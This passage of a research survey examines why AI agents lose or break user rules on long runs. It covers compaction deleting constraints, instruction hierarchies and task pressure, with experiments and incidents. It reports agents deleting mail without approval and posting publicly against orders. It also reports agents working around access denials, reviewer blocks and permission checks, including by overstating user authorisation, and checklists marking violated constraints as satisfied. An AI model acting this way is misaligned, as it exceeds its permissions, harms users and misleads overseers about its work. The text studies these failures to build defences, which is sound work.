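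Fewer rules survive when the summary's word limit is tighter. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The summary also has to record the state of the work, which leaves less room for rules. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue, whereas many rules matter only for continuing correctly. The office assistant needs a record of which folders it has finished to go on sorting, but it can continue without the rule that signed drawings must keep their names.

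Salle and colleagues measured how many instructions were lost in summaries on ProgramBench, where an agent can run a program and has to rebuild it without seeing the source code. The first user message sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't wrap or adapt the original. The summarisation prompt explicitly told the model to include constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary in a run left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

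Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, so they probably wrote most of the late summaries. This may account for some of the rise in omissions over a run.

The same team used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often reconstruct a lost requirement from the code it has already written, but the code doesn't show which files the user told it not to touch.

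This loss doesn't always show up in benchmark scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Saving a full copy of the old transcript to disk didn't raise scores either. The copy could preserve every rule, but an agent has little reason to search it for a rule if nothing indicates that one is missing.

### Which positions survive

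Each compaction method produces its own serial position curve, regardless of the model's attention. Suppose the office assistant's harness compacts at step 222, and "recent text" means the last 40,000 tokens, or 50 steps.

| Method | "Ask before deleting" (system prompt) | Filing policy (tool result, step 2) | Halden ban (after step 4) | Halden permission (after step 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only recent text | Lost, unless the harness protects the system prompt | Lost | Lost | Lost |
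| Keep the system prompt, the opening request and recent text | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Clear old tool results | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Summarise, as OpenCode does | Kept | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary |

Cutting the oldest text produces an extreme recency effect, because the model receives only the last 50 steps. Keeping both ends and cutting the middle produces a U-shaped curve far deeper than the one Liu and colleagues found. An experimenter who plotted obedience against position without checking what the harness had sent the model could mistake either result for a property of the model.

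In Chen's tests, the rule was in the oldest turn. Agents broke it in 38% of episodes when the harness cut the oldest text, in 26% when a model summarised that text, and in none when the harness kept both ends of the transcript. Keeping both ends worked because the rule was at the start. It wouldn't have preserved Mara's ban on writing to Halden, which came a few steps later.

Position also affects what survives summarisation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, added rules such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" to user messages in transcripts of about 100,000 tokens, then shortened the transcripts with several compactors. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. Rules near the end generally survived more often than earlier ones, and survival rates did not rise again at the start.

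They suggest that a rule's distance from the summarisation request matters, because the request comes right after the transcript. When they halved the transcripts to 50,000 tokens, more rules survived from the start and middle, but not from the end. If attention dilution were the only cause, survival should have improved everywhere, so the result fits a recency preference better. But Wang and colleagues report an exception for transcripts full of tool calls, and their research transcripts contained a single user message, so the rule's position couldn't vary. The finding seems to come mainly from ordinary chat transcripts.

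If it holds for agents, the position and deletion accounts overlap, because the summariser is itself a model reading a long transcript, and its position bias may determine which rules the agent loses. For Halden, a summary that favours later text would happen to give the right result, since it would be more likely to keep Mara's permission than her ban.

The 17% average may be too pessimistic for real sessions. Wang and colleagues built each chat transcript by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so there was some reason to treat a rule from the first conversation as expired. In addition, most of the compactors were small open models or simple cutting methods. But each research transcript was a single run, and only 5.4% of the rules in those transcripts survived. In another test, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from real GitHub issues.

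That test also showed an effect similar to rehearsal. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the constraints from GitHub issues, but at most 0.4% of those the experimenters had added near the start. In some sessions, the agent had restated the constraint while working, so the last five turns contained a newer copy.

Compacting earlier, while the transcript is still short, can make each summary more likely to keep a rule, but it also means more summaries. On one set of agent transcripts, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, while the best open model at 100,000 tokens kept 36%. An agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so ten times as often as one that compacts every 100,000. If each summary had an independent 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

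### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of an agent apparently losing a rule this way happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a computer at home. In posts that Willison reproduces, she says she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting her mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to Fortune (2026), her post drew nearly ten million views.

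Yue said that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this diagnosis to her. It is plausible, since she gave the rule in conversation and the deletions began on a much larger inbox. The screenshot she posted shows the agent's commands and her messages, but confirming the diagnosis would require the summary that compaction produced.

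Other explanations fit some of the facts. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue added this inbox and the new rule, so its transcript probably contained many examples of clearing mail without asking. According to the imitation account, the agent would tend to continue that pattern. A summary of unfinished work could also have listed the new inbox as one more to clear.

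The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken literally, this answer contradicts the deletion account, but Yue's question restated the rule, so the agent could have answered this way even if it had no other record of the instruction.

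Deletion doesn't explain as well why her attempts to stop the agent failed. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and the agent kept issuing commands. These messages were the newest text in the conversation, so a compaction that removed older text wouldn't have removed them. A preference for recent text should have made the agent more likely to follow them.

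The agent may not have received the user's messages in time, because OpenClaw can hold messages in a queue while the agent works. In "collect" mode, ordinary messages wait until the active run finishes (*Steering queue*, OpenClaw's current documentation). This was an earlier default, but OpenClaw now passes messages into the run by default. OpenClaw also treats certain phrases as commands to abort. Release notes published shortly after the incident add "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026).

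This suggests that neither phrase had worked as an abort command before, and that the harness handled Yue's messages as ordinary text. If her copy was in collect mode, the model received none of them until its run was over. It would then have failed to stop because the messages arrived too late, a possibility that none of the four accounts covers.

Wang and colleagues re-created the inbox task with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete mail, but was instructed to suggest deletions and not carry them out. When the transcript passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted mail before compaction, but it did so afterward in 30 of them.

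The message to continue arrived only after compaction, so it could explain some of the change. Comparing only the compacted sessions avoids this problem. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) whose summary omitted the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) whose summary included it.

When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. The rule was present and recent in those sessions, so neither its removal nor a weak position explains the deletions. One possible reason is that some summaries changed the task as well as omitting the rule. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam.

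### Taking the rule out and putting it back

Chen's experiments come closest to isolating deletion. Chen calls the resulting loss of control "Governance Decay". Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then gets a series of harmless tasks, followed by a request it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address, so the main result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

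Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. In the three conditions below, each percentage for a single model comes from 27 episodes:

| Model | No rule at all | Rule visible, no compaction | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
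| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 episodes after compaction and in 10 when nobody had given it the rule. For Kimi, the counts were 16 and 13. Chen argues that a summary that omits the rule and presents the pending task as normal can be worse than never stating the rule. But chance could explain both differences.

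Chen's comparison is more convincing. Across five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. These totals include episodes with hostile content, which Chen found can provoke the deletion. For 81 episodes of ordinary compaction, three judge models voted on whether the rule had survived. The violation rate was 0% in the 18 episodes where it had survived and 40% in the 63 where it had not. With only 18 cases, the true violation rate when the rule survives could still be as high as about 15%.

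Summaries that drop a rule might also be worse in other ways, so Chen added the missing rule back to one. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes after reading the original summary and in none after reading the edited one. This is the best evidence for the deletion account because the two texts differed only in the rule.

Chen also checked whether length alone could cause violations. GLM obeyed the rule throughout when it read the full history, so length didn't cause the violations in this experiment. But that history was only 5,900 tokens long, slightly shorter than the office assistant's transcript after five steps, and GLM might not obey a rule that survived in a transcript of 160,000 tokens.

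Another experiment separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. The table shows how often agents broke a rule in each pairing, with 15 episodes per cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed immune in the main test, but it broke the rule about half the time when given DeepSeek's summaries. Its apparent obedience had come largely from its own good summaries. The summariser and the agent both affect the violation rate, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the summariser alone drives the failure. Averaged over agents, the rate ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over summaries, it ranges from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. Once the rule is gone, each agent reverts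 to its default behaviour, which differs between models.

The same fallback explains why the type of rule mattered. Five of the nine tasks used arbitrary company policies, such as writing email only in English or buying nothing above $100 without approval. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points, because training could not have taught the models a particular company's policies. The other four tasks used prohibitions that models tend to respect without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Violations of these rose by only 6 points, because training had already taught the models to refuse most of those requests.

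In a smaller test with three models, Chen delivered the same policies through four channels. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy was a user's standing instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool. It did not raise violations when the policy was in the system message, which is expected because the harness kept that message.

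Violations rose from 0% before the first compaction to 78% after the fourth. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit for the summaries, so these results may overstate how often such failures would happen in practice. The violation rate was 28% with a 15-word limit, which few developers would choose, and 7% with a 300-word limit. But Salle and colleagues found that rules also disappear under a standard summarisation prompt.

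Chen then tested the context managers of existing agent frameworks, with 20 episodes per result. With a summarising component built on LangGraph, DeepSeek's violation rate rose from 0% to 65%. With the official summariser of LangMem, a related product, the rate was 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM. In all 20 episodes with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages, the component removed the rule and DeepSeek then broke it.

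### Keeping rules out of the summariser's reach

If deletion is the cause, the harness can prevent the failure by keeping the rule out of summarisation. In Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, the harness stores each rule separately, adds it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and pinning used about 47 tokens. In three models that Chen tested, pinning didn't cause overcaution. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

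Pinning also moves the rule closer to the current step, so its success could come from the better position. That is unlikely here, because the agents also obeyed the rule perfectly in the original history.

To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any constraint into a list, which the harness appended to the summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. Their compliance test offered two options, so 54% is close to chance. An extractor that reads only user messages would catch both of Mara's instructions about Halden but miss the filing policy, which came from a tool, and the agent's own promise to post a list.

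Chen's pinning works only for rules that the harness can quote, and the harness must also detect when a rule has ended. If it pinned Mara's ban and missed her later permission, it would keep presenting an expired rule as current. A forged withdrawal can also lead the model to drop a rule that is still in force. When a recent message falsely claimed the operator's authority to replace the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%, and labelling the rules as the operator's own lowered this only to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator needs a channel outside the text the model reads, and the same reasoning supports enforcing limits outside the model.

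### When the rule is missing and nothing happens

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replayed recorded runs from two agent frameworks and varied how much text competed for space. A rule in protected system or agent settings survived no matter how much competing text the replay used. The same rule in the ordinary task history disappeared, survived in a weaker form, or remained only because the harness exceeded its budget. The original runs hadn't overflowed by themselves, so the replay doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Also, an agent that loses a rule doesn't always violate it.

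Santos-Grueiro also distinguishes losing a rule from attaching it to the wrong thing. If a summary kept "don't write to the supplier until Mara has spoken to them" word for word but placed it just after a passage about a different supplier, the office assistant would apply it to that supplier and still write to Halden. The summary could still pass a test that only searches it for the rule.

In a separate test of behaviour, Santos-Grueiro recorded no unsafe proposals in 90 trials, and concludes that a missing rule doesn't by itself establish unsafe behaviour. Chen's agents took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes when they had no rule. Much of the difference is probably due to what the agents were asked to do. Chen asked for something that only the rule made wrong, so an agent without the rule broke it by doing what it was asked. An agent that has lost a rule against deleting release files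 may do no harm if nobody asks it to delete any.

A context reset can remove an agent's task as well as its rules. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an entry dated 17 October 2026 from OpenAI's index of reports on its own agents. After a mid-task reset, an agent "pursued an unrelated malicious email task" and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message. It never ran the scripts or sent the email. Deletion may explain why the agent abandoned its assignment, but it doesn't explain where the new task came from. Zava notes that one entry can't show how common such cases are.

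Agents also break rules that are still in the transcript. In the ProgramBench runs of Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, when all three rules against it were still present. The researchers add that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include that rule in its summary, in which case the violation would have caused the deletion.

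## The priority account: the instruction is read but outweighed

In the office runs of Lee and colleagues, agents that broke a rule had usually written it down in their own reasoning first. The priority account is meant to explain such cases, in which the agent has read the rule but a conflicting instruction, the pull of finishing the task, or a habit from training outweighs it. On this account, persistence is a skill learned in training. A model keeps a rule for 200 steps if it has learned to put such rules first, and otherwise it may break the rule at step 5.

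The priority account can explain why failures tend to show up late without assuming that the rule weakens. If an agent has a small, constant chance of giving in each time the rule applies, like the agent that asks before 99% of deletions, it becomes more likely to have broken the rule at least once as the run gets longer. An experimenter who only counts the runs that contain a violation would mistake this for the rule weakening.

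### Ranking instructions by their source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of teaching models which instructions should take priority in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from a stranger. In their example, an email assistant opens a message that tells it to forward the user's entire inbox, and it obeys. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, the model's own output, and finally tool results.

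"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one, and the correct answer followed both. In the second, the two conflicted, and the correct answer was usually the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. After training, the model was 63% better at resisting users who tried to extract the system prompt, but it also began to refuse some harmless requests.

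OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the resulting policy as a narrowing set of acceptable responses. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses and $C_i$ the responses that the instructions of role *i* allow, starting with the highest role. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

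The system prompt requires the office assistant to ask before deleting, and Mara asks it to tidy the drive. Some responses do both, so the two instructions don't conflict. The full drive isn't an instruction from anybody, so ranking Mara above the operator can't explain the forty deleted renderings. If the priority account is right, the system prompt must have been outweighed by the pull of the task or by a habit.

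The formula doesn't settle the Halden case either, because it gives each role a single set and has no rule for combining two messages from the same person. The model has to work out from their order and meaning that Mara's permission cancels her ban.

Whether a model follows the filing policy, which arrived as a tool result, depends on how the model was trained. Wallace and colleagues assumed that any instruction in a web page or tool result was unwanted. A model trained their way would learn to ignore the policy's ban on renaming signed drawings, and an observer might think it had forgotten the ban. Under the formula of Guo and colleagues, the ban holds because it conflicts with no higher-priority instruction.

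### What conflict does to obedience

Most later measurements use IHEval, a 2025 benchmark that sets system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool results against one another. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that performance on IHEval drops sharply when instructions conflict, and that stating their order of priority in the prompt helps little. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-8B with written reasoning scored 84% on the tool tasks when the instructions agreed and 27% when they conflicted. Stating the order of priority raised the score under conflict to 33%.

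*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn conversations, so its results are more useful for studying persistence. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the correct instruction. ISE and VerIH are two kinds of hierarchy training. ISE adds a learned label to each token marking the token's source, while VerIH rewards the model for reasoning to the right priority.

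| Model | No conflict, one turn | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ISE | 42.1 | 36.0 | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0 | 75.1 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 85.6 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with VerIH | 84.6 | 86.3 | 47.6 | 51.7 |

In the three models without hierarchy training, conflict lowered scores by 35 to 60 points, while extra turns without conflict lowered them hardly at all. The priority account predicts this pattern, at least for short conversations.

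The evidence that conflicts get harder over several turns is weaker than the paper suggests. Qwen3-4B's score fell eight points and Qwen3-8B's fell two, but Llama's doubled. Some multi-turn conversations contain a contradiction only in an earlier user message, which may make them easier. Where scores fell, imitation could be responsible. Liu and colleagues suspect that the dialogue history reinforces the format the user asked for.

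Training had large effects, both good and bad. VerIH doubled Qwen3-8B's score on multi-turn conflicts. ISE helped Llama with single-turn conflicts but cut its multi-turn score by more than half and made it worse at following instructions that didn't conflict. A gain on single-turn tests is therefore poor evidence of a gain over a long agent run.

Liu and colleagues also tried to measure how much each role influences an answer. They removed the text of role *R* from the prompt and calculated how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply moved:

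$$I(R) = \text{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{full prompt}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{prompt without } R)\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In single-turn tests of the ISE model, the system prompt generally had more influence than the user on the answers that obeyed it. In multi-turn tests it no longer did, even when the model obeyed. This makes JSD hard to interpret as a measure of priority. Removing the user's text also removes the task, so the user's influence would be large regardless of priority.

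Their remedy, also called IHDec, is more informative. When a lower role has more influence than a higher one, the software computes what the model would write without each role's text, then pushes the answer toward the version without the lower role's text. Llama's score on multi-turn conflicts rose from 31.2% to 50.7%, with no change to its weights. The model could evidently still use the system prompt in many of the cases where it had ignored it. But one of the two versions leaves out the competing text, so part of the gain could come from less dilution.

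All these models are small. Another limit, noted in *IH-Benchmark* (2026), is that IHEval's tool tasks supply ready-made tool calls and results, so the model never chooses its own actions in an environment that changes as it works.

The system role seems to matter less when nothing contradicts the instructions in it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put the same block of up to 160 rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, with the system prompt left empty in the second case. The rules were in nearly the same position both times, so the comparison separates role from position. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash. In Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

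### Reciting a rule while breaking it

A request much milder than a contrary order can outweigh a rule. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models on writing research proposals from briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, such as a budget. Over six turns, the user asked for improvements, such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to restate the constraints, much as Zhu and Yuan had done.

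The models restated the constraints almost perfectly. The table shows how often they did so and still ended with a proposal that stretched or violated at least one hard constraint, according to each of two judge models.

| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
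| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Length is an unlikely cause. The longest conversation filled 6.3% of the context window, and models kept the constraints better when the user wrote only "Continue" for the same number of turns. In Flash-Lite, the share of non-compliant proposals jumped from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, then rose only to 87% by turn 5. Dilution would reduce compliance more steadily, whereas this early jump fits a model that reacts to the first request for something more impressive.

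The violation rates are much less certain than the direction of the effect. The two model judges disagree widely, and Opus classified 91% of the failures as stretched constraints rather than clear violations. In a smaller sample, human raters were stricter than the model judges and found a violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

Kruthof calls the failure "knows-but-violates", but the models may not have known that they were violating anything. They were told to include a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. In 282 cases where five of the models had departed from a constraint, the checklist included that constraint 229 times and marked it as satisfied 223 times. It never flagged a departure. A model might have noticed the problem and concealed it, or it might have added a component without checking the cost against the budget. If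 it didn't check, nothing outweighed the rule, because the model never compared the rule with its plan.

As a reminder, Kruthof had the models go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4. The failure rate fell from 55% to 36% in Qwen3-235B but hardly changed in Llama, Flash-Lite or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the brief's distance from the current turn had been the main problem, those three should have improved too.

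### The Slack instruction and the word "remembering"

Six turns is much shorter than a run that lasts for days. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The company paused access after seeing the model take unwanted actions. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and says that training this ability kept a model aligned for longer.

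OpenAI published no numbers for this, such as failure rates or run lengths. Before restoring access, it also introduced new evaluations, monitoring of entire runs and better controls for users. It has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since, but that can't be credited to the training alone.

In one incident, the model was told to post only to Slack while it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest's instructions were to submit improvements on GitHub. The model found a significant improvement and submitted it there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but several other entrants had already seen the method and later used it.

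If the model read the contest's instructions in a file, they were tool content, and the order to use only Slack outranked them. The model may have seen the GitHub submission as part of finishing the task. But OpenAI doesn't say where the two instructions appeared in the transcript, or whether the model's reasoning mentioned Slack. If the model had reread the contest's instructions just before posting, a preference for recent text would explain its choice equally well.

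OpenAI says earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the GitHub part, which favours the priority account. It suggests that they too tried to follow the contest's instructions, but failed. The newer model probably remembered the Slack instruction at least as well as they did, but was better at carrying out the instruction it had wrongly put first.

OpenAI's word "remembering" sounds more like the position account. So does the phrase "on long rollouts", since a model that simply ranked the instruction too low should also fail in short runs. Deletion is possible too, because a model that works for days may go through many compactions. The training result fits all three accounts, since training could teach a model to give old rules higher attention scores, to keep them in its summaries, or to obey them even when they hinder the task.

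The context of the remark slightly favors the priority account. OpenAI gives the memory problem as an example of its work on the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal, but this is weak evidence. To settle the question, OpenAI would need to report whether the models could state the instructions they had broken, and whether they broke them as often in short runs with the same incentive.

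### The pull of an unfinished task

Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begin just after the model meets a restriction, before the restriction has had time to fade or be removed by compaction. In the first, the model has just met a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. In the second, a reviewing model has just blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra in none.

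Position and deletion can't explain Sol's behaviour in these tests, because the restriction was the newest text in its transcript. Imitation explains it only if the earlier steps contained similar workarounds. The gap between 64% and 5% is hard to interpret because the tests use different tasks, but an error message is a much less explicit prohibition than a refusal that includes instructions.

OpenAI draws a similar distinction, attributing misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness to complete the task and a tendency to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Results from UK AISI in the same document support the second cause. In simulated security exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more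 explicitly.

UK AISI also read Astra's reasoning in a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong. In all of these runs, Astra considered the limits of its assignment, but it still often exceeded them. This is very close to the priority account, but Astra also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it may have judged that the limits didn't matter there.

Anthropic reports comparable behaviour in its own deployment of Claude Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model took actions such as working around a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says these actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal.

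### What training has changed

If persistence is a skill, training should improve it. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules, such as including a certain word in every answer. An attacking model wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it. A short program then scored GPT-5-Mini's answer. The tasks were easy so that a failure would reflect the wrong priority rather than a lack of ability.

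Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 84% to 95% on a test of conflicts between system and user instructions, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer instructions. But the share of ordinary chat questions on which the model beat OpenAI's older o1 fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.99% on OpenAI's own hierarchy tests, in which users try to override system or developer instructions. In these open conflicts, the model almost always follows the higher-priority instruction. But the score doesn't show how obedience changes between step 5 and step 200, and Menon and colleagues found that hierarchy tests were poor predictors of resistance to drift.

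Another set of results in Astra's system card is closer to the office assistant's case. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, both with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval.

| Model | Harmful or unauthorised outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
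| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The older models depended heavily on the text of the policy. Astra behaved almost as well without it, and took no destructive actions in either condition. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so much of what the policy requires was already its default behavior. Later text can't push a trained default further back in the context, and a summary can't omit it. Similarly, Chen's agents mostly respected familiar safety rules after compaction had removed them. But training covers only the behavior a developer thought to include, so a generally cautious model still wouldn't know that Mara wants to speak to Halden first.

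Developers describe how their models behave on long runs more often than they publish measurements. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that Astra generally stays coherent during long tasks better than earlier models, but gives no figure. It also warns that Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files it reads, and that conflicting guidance in those files may make it stop work early. OpenAI advises developers to state which source takes priority.

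For developers who want fewer interruptions, the same guide suggests wording that includes telling the model it needs no permission for reversible tasks. Suppose the architects' office had put that line in its system prompt, just above "Ask the user before deleting anything." The two instructions would have the same rank and nearly the same position. The assistant might then delete the forty renderings without asking if it regarded moving files to the recycle bin as reversible.

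## Distance or content: the controlled comparisons

Models tend to follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models on following a single constraint through long simulated conversations, and accuracy dropped by more than 11%. But a longer conversation puts more text between the rule and the latest reply, and it also contains more of the model's own behaviour and more requests that compete with the rule. The drop therefore fits the position, imitation and priority accounts equally well.

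To separate the effects of distance and content, an experimenter has to vary the distance between a rule and an action while holding constant what the agent did in between, or vary what the agent did while holding the distance constant. The few experiments that attempt this mostly find that content matters more than distance, though they are messier than their abstracts suggest.

### Profits first, emissions later

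Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate the effects of distance and content in *Technical Report*, using the stock-trading simulation they built and Menon and colleagues later used. They tested four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). The system prompt gave the agent the goal of minimising its portfolio's carbon emissions, but told it to maximise profits and ignore emissions until the fund held $5 billion. It then had to immediately put its whole budget into low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones. The agent received no alert when the fund reached $5 billion, so it had to look up the total each quarter. The experimenters had fixed in advance when the total would pass that threshold.

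The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters, which took about 2,900 to 91,000 tokens on average. Arike and colleagues then scored the next ten quarters. For purchases, they compared the share φ of the available money that went into low-emission stocks with the share in a baseline run that had no profit phase:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{run}})$$

If the agent invested 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% after a profit phase, its score was 0.2. A separate inaction score measured how much of the agent's final portfolio was still in high-emission stocks, again relative to the baseline.

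The longer an agent had pursued profits, the more it drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, and at worst it was slightly slow to sell old ones. The models were generally worse at selling than at buying.

A longer profit phase pushes the system prompt further back and also adds examples of chasing profits. To find out which mattered, the team changed what stood in the transcript before the ten scored quarters:

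| In place of the agent's own profit phase | Result |
|---|---|
| One user message that repeats a single token, equal in length to the profit phase | Much less drift, and little increase with length |
| The real user messages, with random strings as the agent's replies and tool results | More drift the longer the phase |
| Nothing, but with the same portfolio | Almost no drift in purchases, and no clear trend |
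| The other model's profit phase (Sonnet and GPT-4o mini only) | GPT-4o mini drifted less, Sonnet more |

One result from the swap between models counts against distance as the explanation for drift. At 32 quarters, Sonnet's profit phase ran to 39,171 tokens and GPT-4o mini's to 30,485. When GPT-4o mini continued Sonnet's transcript, its system prompt was therefore probably further away than in its own transcript, yet it drifted less. The two developers split text into tokens differently, so the real difference in length may be smaller. Most of the individual differences in this test weren't statistically significant.

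Arike and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching is the main cause of drift and that token distance is not a significant one. This is a reasonable reading of the table, but both of the key tests have problems. A single repeated token is about the easiest filler to ignore, and text on the same subject as an instruction draws far more attention away from it than neutral text does. The filler also removed the profit-chasing habit that the agent was supposed to break, so the agent had nothing to switch away from at any distance.

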